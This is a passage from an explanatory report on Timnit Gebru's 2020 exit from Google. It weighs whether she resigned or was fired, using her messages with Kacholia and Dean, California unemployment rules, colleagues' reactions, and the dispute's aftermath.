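The conference was still reviewing the paper when Dean sent his email, and its reviewers later accepted it, Simonite reported. They judged the paper by the conference's standards, not Google's, and they probably knew who had written it because newspapers had already printed its title. Even so, they were the only outside experts formally assigned to decide whether it was fit to publish.

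Other people who read the draft saw little wrong with it. Julien Cornebise, an honorary associate professor at University College London, told WIRED it was "very solid and well-researched." VentureBeat's *In firing Timnit Gebru, Google puts commercial interests ahead of ethics* described the draft's subject as a set of well-understood problems. Neither Cornebise nor VentureBeat was looking for efficiency studies the draft had missed, so their praise does not answer Dean's specific complaints.

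Dean's complaint that the paper ignored relevant research may not have justified asking for its withdrawal. Bender was willing to add citations, and WIRED noted that such additions are common during academic review and seldom a reason to withdraw a paper. Dean raised his complaint about energy so often that, according to Simonite, some Google researchers joked that his tombstone would read "I have an objection to Parrots section three". Many AI researchers could not see why an objection to one section out of eight had not led to a revision instead.

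A reviewer can reasonably reject a survey if its omissions undermine its main conclusions. The omission of research on sparse models came closest to doing that, because this research weakened the link between a model's size and its emissions. But the omission affected only one of the paper's four risks, and the authors could have addressed it in a few sentences. Google had also offered to let the paper go ahead without its employees' names, which would not have fixed any of the omissions.

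## Resignation or dismissal: the messages, the law and Google's later statements

Dean wrote that Gebru had resigned, and she agrees with much of his account of what led to her departure. The Next Web (2020) reported that she acknowledged setting conditions. According to Fortune, she also told Bloomberg that if Google would not address her concerns, she would resign and leave after a transition period. But she denies that this was a resignation, and the message that ended her employment supports her account of the timing.

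### Three messages in three days

Gebru's message to Kacholia of 1 December is not public, so its terms are known only from descriptions. Her colleagues listed three conditions in the staff letter, which Silicon UK's *Support Grows For ‘Fired’ Google AI Expert* quoted at length. She wanted to know who had called for the retraction, have a series of meetings with the Ethical AI team, and understand what research Google would accept. Simonite described the conditions as an account of who had reviewed the paper and how, and a more transparent process for future papers. Dean mentioned only the demand for reviewers' names and their exact feedback, which was probably the easiest to justify refusing.

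Gebru and Dean gave almost the same account of what she proposed to do if Google refused her conditions. In tweets that Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* reproduced, she wrote that she would take her name off the paper if Google met the conditions, and "if not then I can work on a last date". Dean said she would "leave Google and work on an end date". Neither gave a date. According to Simonite, Gebru wanted enough time to make sure her team would not be too destabilised. She also expected more discussion, because she had told Kacholia that she would respond after her holiday.

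Kacholia replied on 2 December. She refused the conditions and wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She said this was because parts of Gebru's message to the women's mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Kacholia also told everyone who reported to Gebru, in writing, that she had accepted Gebru's resignation.

| Message | When Gebru would leave | Role of the mailing-list message |
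|---|---|---|
| Gebru to Kacholia, 1 December | After a transition period, if Google refused her conditions | None known |
| Kacholia to Gebru, 2 December | Immediately | The reason for the earlier date |
| Dean to research staff, 3 December | No date given; Google accepts "her decision to resign" | A separate matter, which Dean regrets |

Kacholia's reply is the best evidence against Dean's account, because it came from Google and shows that she knew Gebru meant to leave later. Gebru had not given notice in the usual way, and Kacholia's reason for changing the date was Gebru's conduct, although employers do sometimes ask people who have resigned to leave at once, especially after a quarrel. Gebru had also told Google what would follow if it refused her conditions, and it refused them. Google could reasonably conclude that she was going to leave, but it was Google's decision that she leave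 that night.

In his email, Dean left out that Google had ended Gebru's employment immediately, and he mentioned the mailing-list message only in the next paragraph, in connection with diversity programmes. He also left out her offer to take her name off the paper, which would have partly met Kacholia's order. Gebru's colleagues were selective too. The passages of the staff letter that Silicon UK quoted describe her conditions as things "she hoped could be met", but do not mention that she had said she would leave otherwise.

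### The message to the mailing list

VentureBeat noted that Gebru did not mention resigning in her message to Brain Women and Allies. In the text that Platformer published, she complained that Google never met its diversity targets and that leaders became less willing to give good ratings to people who spoke up for underrepresented groups. She wrote that 39% of the people Bengio had hired were women, but that he had "zero incentive" to do this.

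Dean told staff that Gebru had urged them "to stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). This was partly fair, since she had dismissed the targets, the documents and the calls for more mentoring as useless. But she suggested that colleagues pursue the same aim by "focusing on leadership accountability" and through outside pressure, and credited the Congressional Black Caucus with forcing technology companies to report their diversity figures. In February 2021 Dean announced that progress on diversity would count in top executives' performance reviews. Simonite thought this might be a quiet admission that Gebru had been right about accountability.

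Parts of the message could have alarmed any employer. Gebru told the list that the year before, she and a colleague had hired lawyers who threatened to sue Google. According to Simonite, the two women had told Dean about an earlier sexual harassment accusation against a male researcher at Google. After the man left, his lawyers accused the women of defaming him, and Google's lawyers advised them to find their own counsel. Google told Bloomberg that it had begun investigating him as soon as it received reports. Gebru was a manager, and she was now describing this dispute to hundreds of employees while encouraging pressure from outside. But Kacholia objected only to "certain aspects" of the message, so it is unclear whether she meant these parts.

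Gebru at first gave the same reason for her departure as Kacholia had. "I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies," she tweeted, as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020). Two weeks later, in an interview carried by WVTF (2020), she said her best guess was that managers "had been looking for a reason to terminate me". Dean's glowing review of her work in October is evidence against his having long planned to dismiss her, though it doesn't show what other executives wanted.

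### The California rule

Gebru's supporters also made a legal argument. Vice reported that under California law, workers who say they intend to resign by a certain date count as fired if their employer then dismisses them immediately. California does have a similar rule, but Vice left out an important condition.

The rule appears in the California Employment Development Department's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135*, part of a guide that state officials use to decide who can receive unemployment benefits. When an employer ends a job before the worker's announced leaving date, "the separation becomes a discharge if the claimant suffers a wage loss". Two rulings by the state's appeals board show how lost wages affect the outcome. In one, a woman gave notice on 24 October that she would leave on 15 November, but her employer let her work only until 31 October and did not pay her for the rest of the notice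 period. The board held that her employer had discharged her. In the other, a woman gave notice on 21 December that she would leave at the end of the month. Her employer sent her away on 26 December but paid her until the end of the month, and the board held that she had quit.

Press accounts do not mention whether Google paid Gebru for any time after 2 December. Even if it did not, her case differs from both of these cases because she had not set a date. Google could point to a third case, in which a woman resigned, effective when her employer found a replacement. The employer told her not to come back before the replacement had started, and the board still held that she had quit. But that woman had resigned and left only the timing open, whereas Gebru had said she would stay if Google met her conditions.

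When it is unclear who ended a job, officials look for the "moving party". If neither side is willing to continue, the California Employment Development Department's *Voluntary Quit VQ 5* defines this as the side that first ended the relationship through words or actions. Google would say that Gebru ended it on 1 December, when she offered to leave. Her supporters would say that Kacholia ended it the next day, because until then Gebru was still working and asking to talk. Her supporters' reading is stronger, since an offer to leave under certain conditions does not by itself end a job.

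The guide also covers honest misunderstandings, in which each side reasonably believes the other ended the job. Officials count these as neither resignations nor discharges. Google would have trouble relying on this provision, because Kacholia's reply shows that she understood Gebru's timetable and rejected it.

Under these rules, a finding that Google had discharged Gebru would have affected any claim she made for unemployment benefits, but it would not have settled whether Google had acted unlawfully. No court or agency appears to have ruled on her departure. The National Labor Relations Board filed a complaint against Google on the day she lost her job, but it concerned the firing of two other employees involved in labour organising.

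### What her colleagues thought

In the staff letter, Gebru's colleagues wrote, "Dr. Gebru did not resign". They based this mainly on her own account, but added that Kacholia had bypassed Bengio, Gebru's manager, when she wrote to Gebru's team. Bengio confirmed this on Facebook, writing that he was stunned by Gebru's removal and that nobody had consulted him, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. He added, "I stand by you, Timnit" (Black Enterprise, 2021). Alex Hanna, another Google AI researcher, told DatacenterDynamics it was strange to receive an email from a vice president "telling you your boss has resigned when your boss hasn't resigned".

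Gebru had sent her offer to Kacholia, and Bengio might not have seen it, so Vice went too far in treating his surprise as evidence that she had not resigned. His statement is better evidence of how quickly Google acted. Kacholia ended a team leader's employment within about a day of receiving her offer, without asking Bengio, who managed her.

One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and recalled an argument on a mailing list for AI papers in the summer of 2020. A colleague had posted enthusiastically about a new text-generating system, and Gebru replied that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. When others continued the discussion without mentioning her reply, she accused them of ignoring her and called this a common and toxic pattern. The researcher thought that episodes like this made some people avoid her or certain technical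 subjects. Gebru accepted that the argument had become heated but said it had been productive.

Simonite reported that even people who thought Gebru had behaved badly for a corporate researcher considered Google's response ham-handed. They could accept that Google had grounds for complaint and still think that ending her job overnight was a mistake.

### How the email shaped the dispute

In the days after Gebru's departure, a Google spokesperson responded to VentureBeat's questions with a link to the leaked text of Dean's email. On 9 December, the company was still declining to comment and referring reporters to the email, according to Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*.

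Google referred Agence France-Presse to the version Dean had posted himself, in which he explained the decision differently. SBS's *Google researcher Timnit Gebru wrote a staff email about ‘marginalised voices’* quoted him as writing that gaps in the paper "prevented us from being comfortable putting Google affiliation on it". That phrase does not appear in the leaked email. This objection is milder than saying the paper didn't meet a bar for publication, because a company can decline to put its name on a paper that is good enough to publish. It also fits Kacholia's order better, since she had been willing to let the paper go ahead without the Google authors' names.

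The petition grew while Google was giving this answer. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that more than 1,400 people had signed by mid-morning in California on 4 December, nearly 600 of them from Google. Five days later the total had passed 5,300, including over 2,200 Google employees. The signatories wanted Dean and the others responsible to explain to the Ethical AI team how they had rejected the paper, and they wanted Google to explain it to the public too.

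Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to all staff on 9 December. He promised to review what had happened and apologised that Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" and led some employees to question their place at the company. Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) reported that the message made the anger worse. An Associated Press report on NDTV noted that Pichai, unlike Dean, called Gebru's exit neither a resignation nor a firing. He wrote that she had "left Google unhappily". Gebru replied that Pichai was sorry for how the affair had played out but not for what Google had done to her.

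A week later, members of Gebru's former team sent management a list of demands that included an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's removal from their chain of command (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020). On the same day, Representative Yvette Clarke, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to ask how Google planned to review Gebru's firing and what its policies were for publishing research (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2020). Mitchell had earlier told executives that publishing the paper would strengthen the case that Google could police itself, an ability these members of Congress were now questioning.

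The internal inquiry ended in February 2021. Dean told staff he was sorry that Google had not "handled this situation with more sensitivity", but the company did not withdraw its claim that Gebru had resigned. He also announced changes to how Google reviewed research. In May, he told CNET that Google had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

By then the Ethical AI team had lost both its leaders. Google fired Mitchell on 19 February for breaking its code of conduct and security rules. She had used an automated script to collect notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender. David Baker, a director who had spent 16 years at the company, resigned over Gebru's treatment. Bengio announced his resignation in April and went to Apple. His farewell note did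 not mention the firings.

### Later statements

Reuters reported in April 2021 that Google said it had accepted Gebru's "offer to resign". That wording is closer to what she had proposed than the "decision to resign" in Dean's email, but it still leaves out that Google chose the date. When Simonite's article appeared in June, Google still maintained that she had resigned.

Gebru did not change her account either. In a March 2022 interview published by Fortune (2022), she discussed the research institute she had founded after leaving and said that once she "got fired from Google", she knew many large technology companies would blacklist her.
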